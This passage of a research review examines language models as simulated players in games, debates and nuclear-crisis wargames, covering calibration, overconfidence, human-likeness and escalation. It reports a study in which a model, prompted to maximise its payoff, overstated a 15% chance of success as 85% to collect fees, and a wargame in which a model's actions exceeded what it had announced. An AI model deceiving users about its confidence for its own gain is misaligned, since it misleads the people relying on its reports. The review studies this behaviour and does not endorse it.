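Flash-Lite is clearly worse than the other Gemini models, but the remaining rows are too close to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result of 4 out of 8 could even reflect good calibration if most of its stated probabilities were only a little above 50%.

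A badly calibrated player can still win. In one game, Flash-Lite gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece, another 20%, and a third none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece was the royal one. Among 91 captures where the model had named at least two candidates, the captured square was on its list only 24 times. A win rate would count the lucky game as a success, so it wouldn't show a designer whether players can deduce which piece is royal.

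### Beliefs that researchers can compute

In small betting games, researchers can work out what a player should believe. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) did this for three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. It measured how much probability each model would have to move between the possibilities to match the belief that would be correct against a near-perfect opponent.

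The models' estimates were off by 25 to 29 percentage points on average. An even guess was off by 34 to 35 points, but a player that never revised its starting odds was off by only 17 to 23, so the models would have come closer by ignoring everything their opponents did. Kuhn poker was a partial exception, since all three models were better calibrated there than an even guess. The models are small and old, and the "correct" belief assumes a near-perfect strategy that only one of their four opponents played.

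Training can improve forecasts. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a two-choice game of hide-and-seek against programs that learn from their opponent. Each program's true probability of choosing either option was known, so the (*p* − *q*)² part of the score could be measured directly. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 28 percentage points, worse than the 24 points from always forecasting 50%. Training on the true probabilities cut the error to 10 points.

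That figure depends on a prompt that describes the type of opponent. On a new set of games, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 11 points to 23. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error to 18. All of these forecasts were about recorded games, so they don't show that the model would play better.

GPT-5.4, a frontier model, had a similar difficulty. When the prompt included the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%. But in a separate test, its own estimates of those beliefs were off by 16 points, while always answering 50% would have been off by 11. If a harness can compute a probability with ordinary code, it should probably put it in the prompt, although the good calibration then comes from the harness rather than the model.

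### Both sides expect to win

A player's estimate of its chance of winning is harder to check than its guess about hidden cards, which can be compared with the actual cards. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided this problem by using debates that exactly one side wins. The two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so calibrated estimates would average 50% across all the debaters, whoever won.

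Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, with three speeches per side. Each side wrote its opening speech before seeing the other's case. In later rounds, both sides could read all earlier speeches. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the second and 83.3% after the last. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides ended above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen go slightly too far in calling this logically impossible, because each side bets before it reads the other's latest speech, and two players with different information can both have good reason to be confident. But different information can't explain an average of 83%.

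Differences in skill can't explain the overconfidence either. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. Some of the excess may come from the prompt's wording, which told models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, because a bet isn't quite the same as a probability.

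For a human comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied far more than the models' opening bets, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Unlike nearly all the models, some students evidently expected to lose.

Prompting models to consider why their opponent could win mostly stopped their confidence from climbing, though it still started high. Their average confidence that they would win rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. All ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the AI judges were too inconsistent to establish who had won.

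Growing confidence is sometimes justified. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discuss questions about cause and effect until they settle on an answer. A model that defended its answer against criticism became no less sure of it. But the discussions corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence, and a model that has just corrected an error has some reason to be surer.

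### Risky moves

In an early study, *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined by hand 157 turns that GPT-4 played against conventional programs. They classed 15.7% of the errors as overconfidence, meaning the model overlooked a risk while pursuing a larger reward. Actions that didn't fit the model's own plan made up 45.1% of the errors, missed chances to win immediately or prevent an immediate loss made up 33.3%, and misreading the board and miscalculating made up 9.8% each.

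These shares add up to 114%, so some turns must fall under more than one heading. They match 8, 23, 17, 5 and 5 cases out of 51, which was probably the number of faulty turns. The figure for overconfidence would then come from only eight moves by a 2023 model. It also isn't based on stated probabilities, so GPT-4 may have misjudged the risks or never considered them.

Newer models differ widely in how much risk they take. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 at Texas Hold'em. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put money into about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in roughly 18% to 23%. When the researchers raised the main forced bet from 10 to 200 chips without giving anyone more chips, most models joined fewer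 hands, but Gemini hardly changed.

At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%. GPT-5.4 also won 58% of the hands it entered, the highest share of the six models, so its boldness doesn't seem to come simply from misjudging its cards. But a player can win many hands and still lose money if a few of its losses are large. To tell boldness from overconfidence, a researcher would have to ask the model to estimate its chances before each bet and compare those estimates with the true odds.

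### Mistaken confidence and confidence for gain

A stated probability may also be a bluff. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, separated bluffing from honest error by telling the model its true chance of success. On each task, the chance was either 85% or 15%, and gpt-oss-120b had to report one of these figures to a user. The user then either did the task alone or paid the model a fee to attempt it. The model kept the fee even if it failed. A model that exaggerated in the first of the two rounds could earn a fee but might lose the user's trust in the second.

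The prompt gave the model its true chance on each task. When that chance was 15%, the model still reported 85% on 56% of the tasks, and poor calibration can't explain this exaggeration. The model almost never understated a high chance.

The researchers then gave the model real mathematics questions without stating its chances. When asked directly, it was 82.2% confident on average and right 72.6% of the time, a gap of 9.6 points. In the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less informative. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% in it.

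The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent, whose report need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that one model will bluff when its role allows it, but doesn't show that models exaggerate unprompted. Bluffing can also be good play. Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty is never an equilibrium in their two-round game. If users believed every report, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so the model could exaggerate safely.

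A player in a simulation may announce a probability to influence its rivals, so researchers should also collect a private estimate. Comparing the two can show whether the player is bluffing. In the debates between identical models, the average opening bet was 63.5% when the opponent could see it and 64.1% when it was private. Because the difference was so small, those models seem to have been mistaken rather than bluffing.

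### When confidence decides the outcome

Suppose two governments dispute a territory worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 points from a war, so both would prefer an even split. If both put it at 73%, about the confidence the debating models started with, each expects 63 points. No division of 100 points gives both sides 63, so they fight. An analyst could easily attribute the war to the scenario when the players' confidence caused it.

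A player surrenders only if it expects to lose. If a government would give up once its estimated chance of winning fell below 30%, models that start near 73% and grow more confident each round will almost never surrender. The college debaters' average of 65% is also above that threshold, but their estimates varied so much that some pairs would have included a side ready to concede. Threats and bluffs also work only on a player that considers losing possible, so even a well-chosen warning might fail to deter a simulated attack.

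A researcher can test for this by recording players' private estimates during play and repeating some games with a prompt that asks each side why it might lose. If the number of wars falls sharply, the original result depended on the players' confidence. The calibrated version may not be the better simulation, because real leaders can be overconfident too, and a player that stands in for one may need to be overconfident about as often.

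## Whether simulated players behave like people

A good stand-in for people might need to share their overconfidence and other weaknesses. In the *ultimatum game*, a standard bargaining experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $1, with another. They divide it as proposed if the other player accepts, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. A receiver who cares only about money would accept a single cent, so a proposer facing such receivers should offer no more than that.

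People often reject low offers even though they would earn more by accepting. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, cite experiments in which receivers turned down offers of 10% about 90% of the time. If a dollar is being split, a proposer who offers such receivers 10 cents earns 0.1 × 90 = 9 cents on average, while one who offers half usually keeps 50. A designer who tested a bargaining rule only with players that maximize their earnings would wrongly conclude that very low offers work.

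A model can also resemble people in some ways but not others. Suppose half the people who play Reed sell all their grain at once, and the other half hoard it until the last turn. A model that always sells half its grain at once and keeps the rest until the last turn matches the average, but no person plays that way. A model that picks one of the two plans at random also matches the spread. It may still learn differently from people, if they give up hoarding after losing a few games and the model never does.

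### An early favourable result

Sreedhar and Chilton had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game. Each player was either "greedy" or "fair", and each of the four pairings played ten games. In one setup, a single model wrote strategies for both players and then narrated the game. In the other, each player had its own copy of the model, without access to the other player's personality. With GPT-4, 87.5% of the games between separate copies fit human behavior (35 of 40, though the paper's conclusion gives 85%), compared with 50% of the single-model games.

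To fit, a fair proposer had to open by offering 40 to 60 cents, and a greedy proposer by offering less than 50. A fair receiver had to accept 40 cents or more and refuse anything lower, while a greedy receiver had to hold out for more than 50. In later rounds, proposers were supposed to raise their offer slightly after a refusal, and receivers to settle for less as the game neared its end. The researchers based these ranges on published experiments.

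Forty identical games with 50-cent offers between fair players would all pass, so the test doesn't measure how much play varies. It also fails some play that is probably common among people. One greedy receiver planned to refuse anything below 40 cents, gradually give way, and take whatever it could get in the last round. This counted as an error because a greedy receiver should want more than half. The study is better evidence that separate copies stay in character than that they bargain like people.

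### Experts in a crisis

The most direct comparison for wargames is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), based on a game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The version published in October 2024 had 107 experts.

The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a carrier group faces a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. Over two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, some peaceful and some violent. Between the moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfires and causes casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material and the backgrounds of six players. In each game, a single model wrote the whole team's discussion and decisions. Each model played 80 games.

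| Team | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of aggressive actions in the second move after de-escalating ones in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

"About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a loose standard with samples this small. If around half the teams choose an action, the gap between 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones has to reach roughly 18 percentage points to be significant.

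GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but GPT-4 came closest to them in how a restrained first move affected the second. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese vessels. Counting every action equally can hide a difference like this, even when the action could start a war.

The simulated discussions were poor, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better ones than GPT-3.5. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Simulating a discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but it also made all three models choose more actions, which moved them further from the experts.

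The researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant change in any model's actions. This is a serious problem for analysts who plan to run wargames with players whose backgrounds they write into the prompt.

One model spoke for six people, which may be part of the problem. GPT-4 also did worse in the ultimatum game when it spoke for both sides. Separate copies might argue more, but Lamparth and colleagues leave that question open. They expect more capable models to hold less farcical discussions. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with newer models, so we don't know whether a team of pacifists simulated in 2026 would behave like pacifists.

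### Guessing what the others will guess

Newer evidence comes from simpler games. In the number-guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *Level-k reasoning* describes players by how many steps they think ahead:

| Level | What the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it picks without a strategy | 50 on average |
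| 1 | The others average 50 | 50 × 2/3 = 33.3 |
| 2 | The others are at level 1 | 33.3 × 2/3 = 22.2 |
| 3 | The others are at level 2 | 22.2 × 2/3 = 14.8 |

A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. As *k* grows, the guess approaches 0, which is the game's equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their guess if everyone picks 0.

In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average first guess was 36.7, which made the winning number about 24.5. A level-2 player would have missed it by just over 2, while a player who chose the theoretically perfect 0 would have missed by more than 24 and lost. The average also hides how much the guesses varied. Many people guessed between about 22 and 33, and a smaller group guessed 50 or more.

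In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model mostly guessed one or two numbers. The largest answered 44.44 at every setting of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. This is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so the model may have started its reasoning from 100 instead of 50.

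Raising the temperature mostly scattered a model's answers around the same number, rather than producing a mix of players who think one step ahead and players who think two. Pooling players with different settings had a larger effect, increasing Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Even if a pooled group matches the spread of human answers, its answers can still be distributed differently.

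Teo also concludes that larger models reason more steps ahead, but the guessing game gives only weak support for this. The guesses fall steadily with size only if two of the six models are left out. Four models would line up perfectly by chance one time in 24, which matches the reported p-value of 0.042. One of the omitted models, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 with its weights stored in 4 bits each, like a near-perfect reasoner, and 44.5 with 8 bits, like a beginner. Few researchers would think to report this setting.

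### Cooperation that doesn't wear off

Teo's other game tests whether play changes over time. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 net, while the group receives 1.6 in total. People typically give about half at first and less in later rounds. Among 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

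The models' contributions rose slightly, by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 tokens per round. None of the six model sizes matched the distribution of human contributions. Teo measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average distance for each size was between 0.40 and 0.52.

The largest model's answers looked much more like people's when it was asked a single hypothetical question. For each extra token that the other players were said to give on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. But when it played all ten rounds, its contributions didn't decline as people's do, and it almost never gave less in the last round when the prompt announced that the round was the last.

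Teo's explanation is that a model recalls a level of play suited to the type of game and keeps to it without updating its beliefs between rounds. A simpler possibility is that the groups, each made up of copies of one model, contained no free-rider whose selfishness would discourage the others. Placing one model among three recorded human players would distinguish the two explanations. The finding also may not extend to stronger models, since Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

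### Better reasoning, weaker resemblance

More capable models do not necessarily play more like people. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models of early 2025 guessed around 18 in the number game, reasoning about two and a half steps ahead, while people guessed 37. GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bids in the auction study were also unlike people's.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models and people on the same two-player games. People made fewer textbook choices as the games became more complex (a correlation of −0.44). Several models showed nearly the same correlation (−0.40 to −0.42), but for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, it was only −0.18. A designer who used GPT-OSS to find rules that confuse people would probably miss some.

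How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which studies individuals' risky choices rather than games, reports that reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 differ from people considerably more than conversational models do. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics was somewhat less humanlike than the ordinary version. But larger models generally resembled people more than smaller ones did, and the reasoning variant of Olmo-3-7B was slightly more humanlike than its counterpart.

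*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) treats a human decision as a rational baseline plus a correction for everything else that influences people, and argues that models are reliable stand-ins only where the correction is small. This rule fits the guessing game well. It fits sharing games less well, because the same paper reports that models split money more fairly than people do even in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. A selfish player would keep everything there, so the models are further from that baseline than people are. A designer therefore can't assume that a model errs towards selfish calculation, since it may be too shrewd in one game and too generous in another.

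### Learning from one game to the next

New players usually play differently by their fifth game, and a rule that seems unfair to beginners may stop mattering once they learn to deal with it. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) recorded 709 games by 32 people. Each person in the final analysis played at least 11 games of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, or a puzzle in which the player places walls to trap a cat.

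Each game has a tempting beginner's move. In Othello, it is to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave a player with few legal moves later. The researchers used a search program to score the alternatives and see whether people stopped making it. By their last games, 10 of 11 Othello players chose better moves in critical positions, and all 12 Four in a Row players agreed more often with the program's best move. The median win rate rose only from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games, so counting only wins would have missed most of the learning.

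Four types of language model agent, which revise their strategies or memories between games, showed no such steady progress, improving for a while and then slipping back. One agent had already noted that it should close shared exits early in the cat puzzle, but it waited until the cat was next to the edge and lost. It made much the same mistake in the next game, although its notes were even longer. Guo and colleagues do not name the language model behind these agents, so the failures may be due to a weak model as much as to this way of learning.

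*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), a study with current models, reports different results. It uses 20 text games invented for the study, with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player win promotion, but working hard does not. Players had five or ten attempts to discover such rules. Between 21 and 30 students tried each game.

| Player | Average best score | Average gain from early to late attempts |
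|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| All students | 43.6 | 10.4 |

The average student scored below 30 of the 31 combinations of model and harness. The researchers emphasise that the best people outscored every agent, but they picked the best of more than 20 students separately for each game and compared that person with a model's average over three runs. The leading models now learn too well to show a designer how a typical newcomer will cope, which is the opposite of the problem Guo and colleagues describe. The agents could also write and run programs, which the students could not do.

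People seemed to explore more than agents. Their action sequences had an average similarity of 0.54 from one attempt to the next, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a setback, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). This second difference could be due to chance because there were so few human cases. The researchers also included only the three top-scoring people in each game, and the agents ran on the older Claude Opus 5.

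One very human detail in the logs is that the two best students in a game about working out a hidden formula made dozens of test moves at first and then almost none. One went from 40 to 17, 17, 1 and 0 over five attempts. They may have been confident, tired or bored. A designer can learn something from a bored playtester that they can't learn from a model that doesn't tire.

### How people negotiate

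It is harder to score how closely models resemble people in conversation, because there is no best move to compare with. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) counted eight tactics in messages from online Diplomacy games between people, including proposing moves, sharing information, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. At 1,000 points in these games, they had three models each write the next message. They then compared how often the models and the people used each tactic per sentence.

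Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human pattern. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, which fits the finding that reasoning models resemble people less. All three models had particular trouble with reassurance and with expressing personal thoughts.

The team then trained the models on 18,420 human messages, which narrowed the gap, most of all for rapport, compliments and apologies. The training messages came only from players who went on to gain territory, so the models learned to sound like people who were doing well. A designer may also need to simulate players who are losing. Comparing frequencies is a limited test, since a model that apologises as often as people do may still apologise at the wrong moment. The team used a language model to do the counting, and none of the trained models played a full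 game.

### Training on players' reviews

Apart from the trained Diplomacy negotiators, the other players in this section relied on a prompt to make them act like people. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B on 150,000 reviews by real players of 1,727 board games, together with the rulebooks. They sorted the reviewers into five types, including the "System Purist", who wants balance and strategy, and the "Social Lubricator", who wants a lively party. The types disagree sharply. For the adventure game Talisman, the type that liked it most gave an average rating of 7.1, while the System Purists gave 3.4.

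MeepleLM reviews games without playing them. It reads a rulebook and a description of one type of player, reasons about what would happen at the table, and writes a rating and a review. The researchers tested it on 207 games they had kept out of the training data, with 100 simulated reviews for each. They compared the distributions of simulated and human ratings using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of rating points by which the simulated ratings would have to shift to reproduce the human distribution. They also measured how closely each model's ranking of the games matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

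| Model | Distance from the human spread of ratings | Agreement with the human ranking of games |
|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| MeepleLM trained without player types | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.01 | 0.05 |

Training took MeepleLM, a small model, from the worst match with the spread of human scores to the best. GPT-5.1 tended to give every game a middling score. Even without player types, MeepleLM came closer to the human spread than either commercial model, so most of the improvement came from training on reviews. MeepleLM ranked the games only slightly better than the much larger models did, and none of them ranked the games well. The training would therefore help a designer a lot in predicting whether a game will divide its audience, but only a little in choosing between two prototypes.

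The researchers gave MeepleLM an advantage by matching its mix of player types for each game to the game's real reviewers. A designer of a new game couldn't do this, because nobody knows before publication who will review it, and a wrong guess would distort the predicted spread. People who post reviews online are also more enthusiastic about board games than most people who play them.

Similar training could work for choices as well as opinions. *Divergent Minds* cites work in which training on past social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36% closer to the distribution of human responses. For the merchants' game, the designer would collect records of people buying, hoarding and haggling, then train a model to predict their next action. An entirely new game has no such records until people play it.

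## Whether the outcome comes from the rules or from the model and its prompt

People run simulations to learn what a situation or a set of rules leads to. When language models play, the result may instead come from the choice of model, the goals in its prompt or the list of actions it is given. *RuleSmith*'s rules, for instance, were balanced only for some pairings of players. In the merchants' game, a price war could come from the trading rules or from the line in Reed's prompt about finishing richer than Slate.

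Nuclear-crisis games are a good test case because researchers have run them in several ways and reported very different results. In one tournament, nearly every game escalated to nuclear use. In another set of games, the players kept finding ways out of the crisis until the researchers gave one side a new instruction.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

The debate began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which simulated eight invented nations interacting for 14 days. In each game, all eight were played by one of five models, all now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or GPT-4-Base. Every day, each nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences, and its description was added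 to the next day's prompts.

The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4:

| De-escalation | Status quo | Posturing | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 60 |

A nation's *escalation score* for a day is the sum of the scores for its actions. Starting peace talks, holding a military exercise and launching a nuclear strike on the same day would score −2 + 4 + 60 = 62. At these values, a nation would have to start peace talks 30 times to offset one nuclear strike.

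The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting situations, and no model's average score fell significantly over the 14 days in any of them. In the neutral situation, where no attack had taken place, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that makes chatbots helpful and less harmful, did so in about 7%.

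Even the neutral situation gave the players reasons to fight. In the prompt, the nation Orange wanted its historic borders back by any available means, and the nation Blue had a rating of 10 out of 10 for willingness to use force. The menu of actions included the note that a full nuclear attack "can lead to territorial expansion". When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not. Those two had taken almost none before the change, so there was little room for a drop.

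A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral game with the small Mistral 7B. A prompt of under 50 words asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score from 6.4 to 2.8. Setting the temperature close to zero cut it to 3.3. Elbaum and Panter conclude that users can control escalation with little effort. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who wants to learn about crises, because a short prompt and a software setting each roughly halved the score.

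### Signals, actions and memory

Payne's tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Each player's prompt included what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed in the prompt for longer.

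This design can reveal deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the conflict was well into the nuclear levels, its actions usually went further than it had announced.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons, in 95% of games, and threats of strategic strikes on cities in 76%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the engine sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to simulate accidents. The models differed in how often they reached each level:

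| Model | Tactical nuclear level or higher | Strategic threat or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% |

With 14 results per model (a model's game against itself counts as two), most of these differences could be chance. The change in GPT-5.2's play is harder to attribute to chance, because the model reached the tactical level in one of six results without a deadline and in all eight with one.

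The games with deadlines also used different stories from the open-ended games. In one, the opponent planned to overthrow the player's government. In another, the prompt included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Adding a deadline to one of the open-ended stories, and removing it from one of the others, would separate them.

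### What the engine rewarded

Payne's engine gave each of the 30 available actions a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. If one side launched a full conventional assault (80) and the other a limited nuclear strike (450), the side that launched the nuclear strike gained territory. The models received the resulting changes in territory but not the values.

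Another rule made early nuclear use more attractive. Until one side had crossed the tactical threshold, the engine counted a threat against cities as only 350 instead of 850 or 950. A player could therefore make its threats count for more by using a smaller nuclear weapon first.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu in about 650 decisions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding widens the gap in the opponent's favour under the engine's rules. Several prompts also warned that the player would lose its allies or its global standing if it backed down.

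The 95% figure is also weak evidence that the models are unusually aggressive, because players choosing at random would reach the tactical level in even more games. A game reaches that level when either side chooses an action valued at 450 or above, which includes two threats as well as actual strikes. Six of the 30 actions qualify, so a random player would choose one 20% of the time. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions for the two sides together, and random players would reach the tactical level in 1 − 0.8³², or more than 99%, of games that long. The missing concessions are better evidence that the models weren't choosing at random, since eight of the 30 actions were concessions.

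The engine can't explain all the differences between games, however. Under the same rules and the same story about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never did more than hint that they were considering nuclear weapons. This was the only one of the 21 games that stayed below the tactical level.

### The same model without an opponent

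Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models with standalone questions. Each escalation question described a crisis and offered five choices: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models had no opponent to respond to and no territory to win. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

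A percentage of answers isn't comparable with a percentage of games. If each side independently used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, about 48% of 16-turn games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³²). That is still only half of Payne's figure, so the format probably matters, though the crises also differed.

Details of the question also mattered. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but made no significant difference for the other five models. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game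 about Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, again by different amounts.

Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a single game may not show what a model usually does.

### Three games with different results

League and Dawson expected to see the same escalation when they put two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. In the first game, the players set their own goals, described their moves freely, and avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

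League and Dawson ran each game only a few times. If that means three, the largest possible difference between the second and third games would be nuclear use in all three runs of one and none of the other. Even if the instruction had no effect, three nuclear outcomes in six runs would all fall in the same game 10% of the time. More runs would show whether the instruction matters in this crisis, but not why Payne's players escalated, because his game had different goals and a different menu of actions, as League and Dawson point out.

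### Three explanations

Panda and Reddie trace the escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials usually voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn an unusually aggressive version of how leaders think.

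GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later safety training, was far more violent than GPT-4, which fits this account. However, GPT-4-Base also follows instructions less well and received a shorter prompt. Training text alone can't easily explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in one set of games and so aggressive in another.

The second explanation is the objective. The players in League and Dawson's third game presumably had the same training as those in the second, so the new instruction is the most likely cause. Correcting the rulebooks in *GENSTRAT* rarely changed a decision, but those corrections didn't change the players' objective.

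The objective in the prompt can change the outcome without making the simulation wrong. If the real Red government is determined to win the dispute, the games that leave out that instruction are the misleading ones. Leaving the goal out doesn't make a player neutral either, because the model then has to supply its own. An analyst needs evidence for the objective in the prompt, just as for the number of missiles.

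The third explanation is that the menu of actions shapes the outcome. In *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list can draw attention to nuclear options, and a third of the actions on Payne's list involved nuclear weapons. Menus can also leave out what a player would prefer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24, each time to propose cooperation with conditions attached. However, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to an option already on the list, and only one of 40 across all topics had a nuclear element. Letting players choose moves without a list does not guarantee restraint, as League and Dawson's nuclear game shows.

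### Changing one thing at a time

The first study that League and Dawson propose, which varies the objective and the type of move, needs four versions of the game:

| | Red sets its own goals | Red must settle the dispute on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from a menu | A | B |
| Free moves | C | D |

A and B differ only in the objective, and A and C only in the type of move. The objective matters if nuclear use rises from A to B and from C to D, and the type of move matters if nuclear use is higher in A and B than in C and D.

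A coder who doesn't know Red's objective could match each free move to the nearest menu item, so that the same engine resolves every game and an adjudicator's rulings don't affect the comparison. A fifth version, in which escalating further than the opponent no longer wins territory, would test the effect of the scoring.

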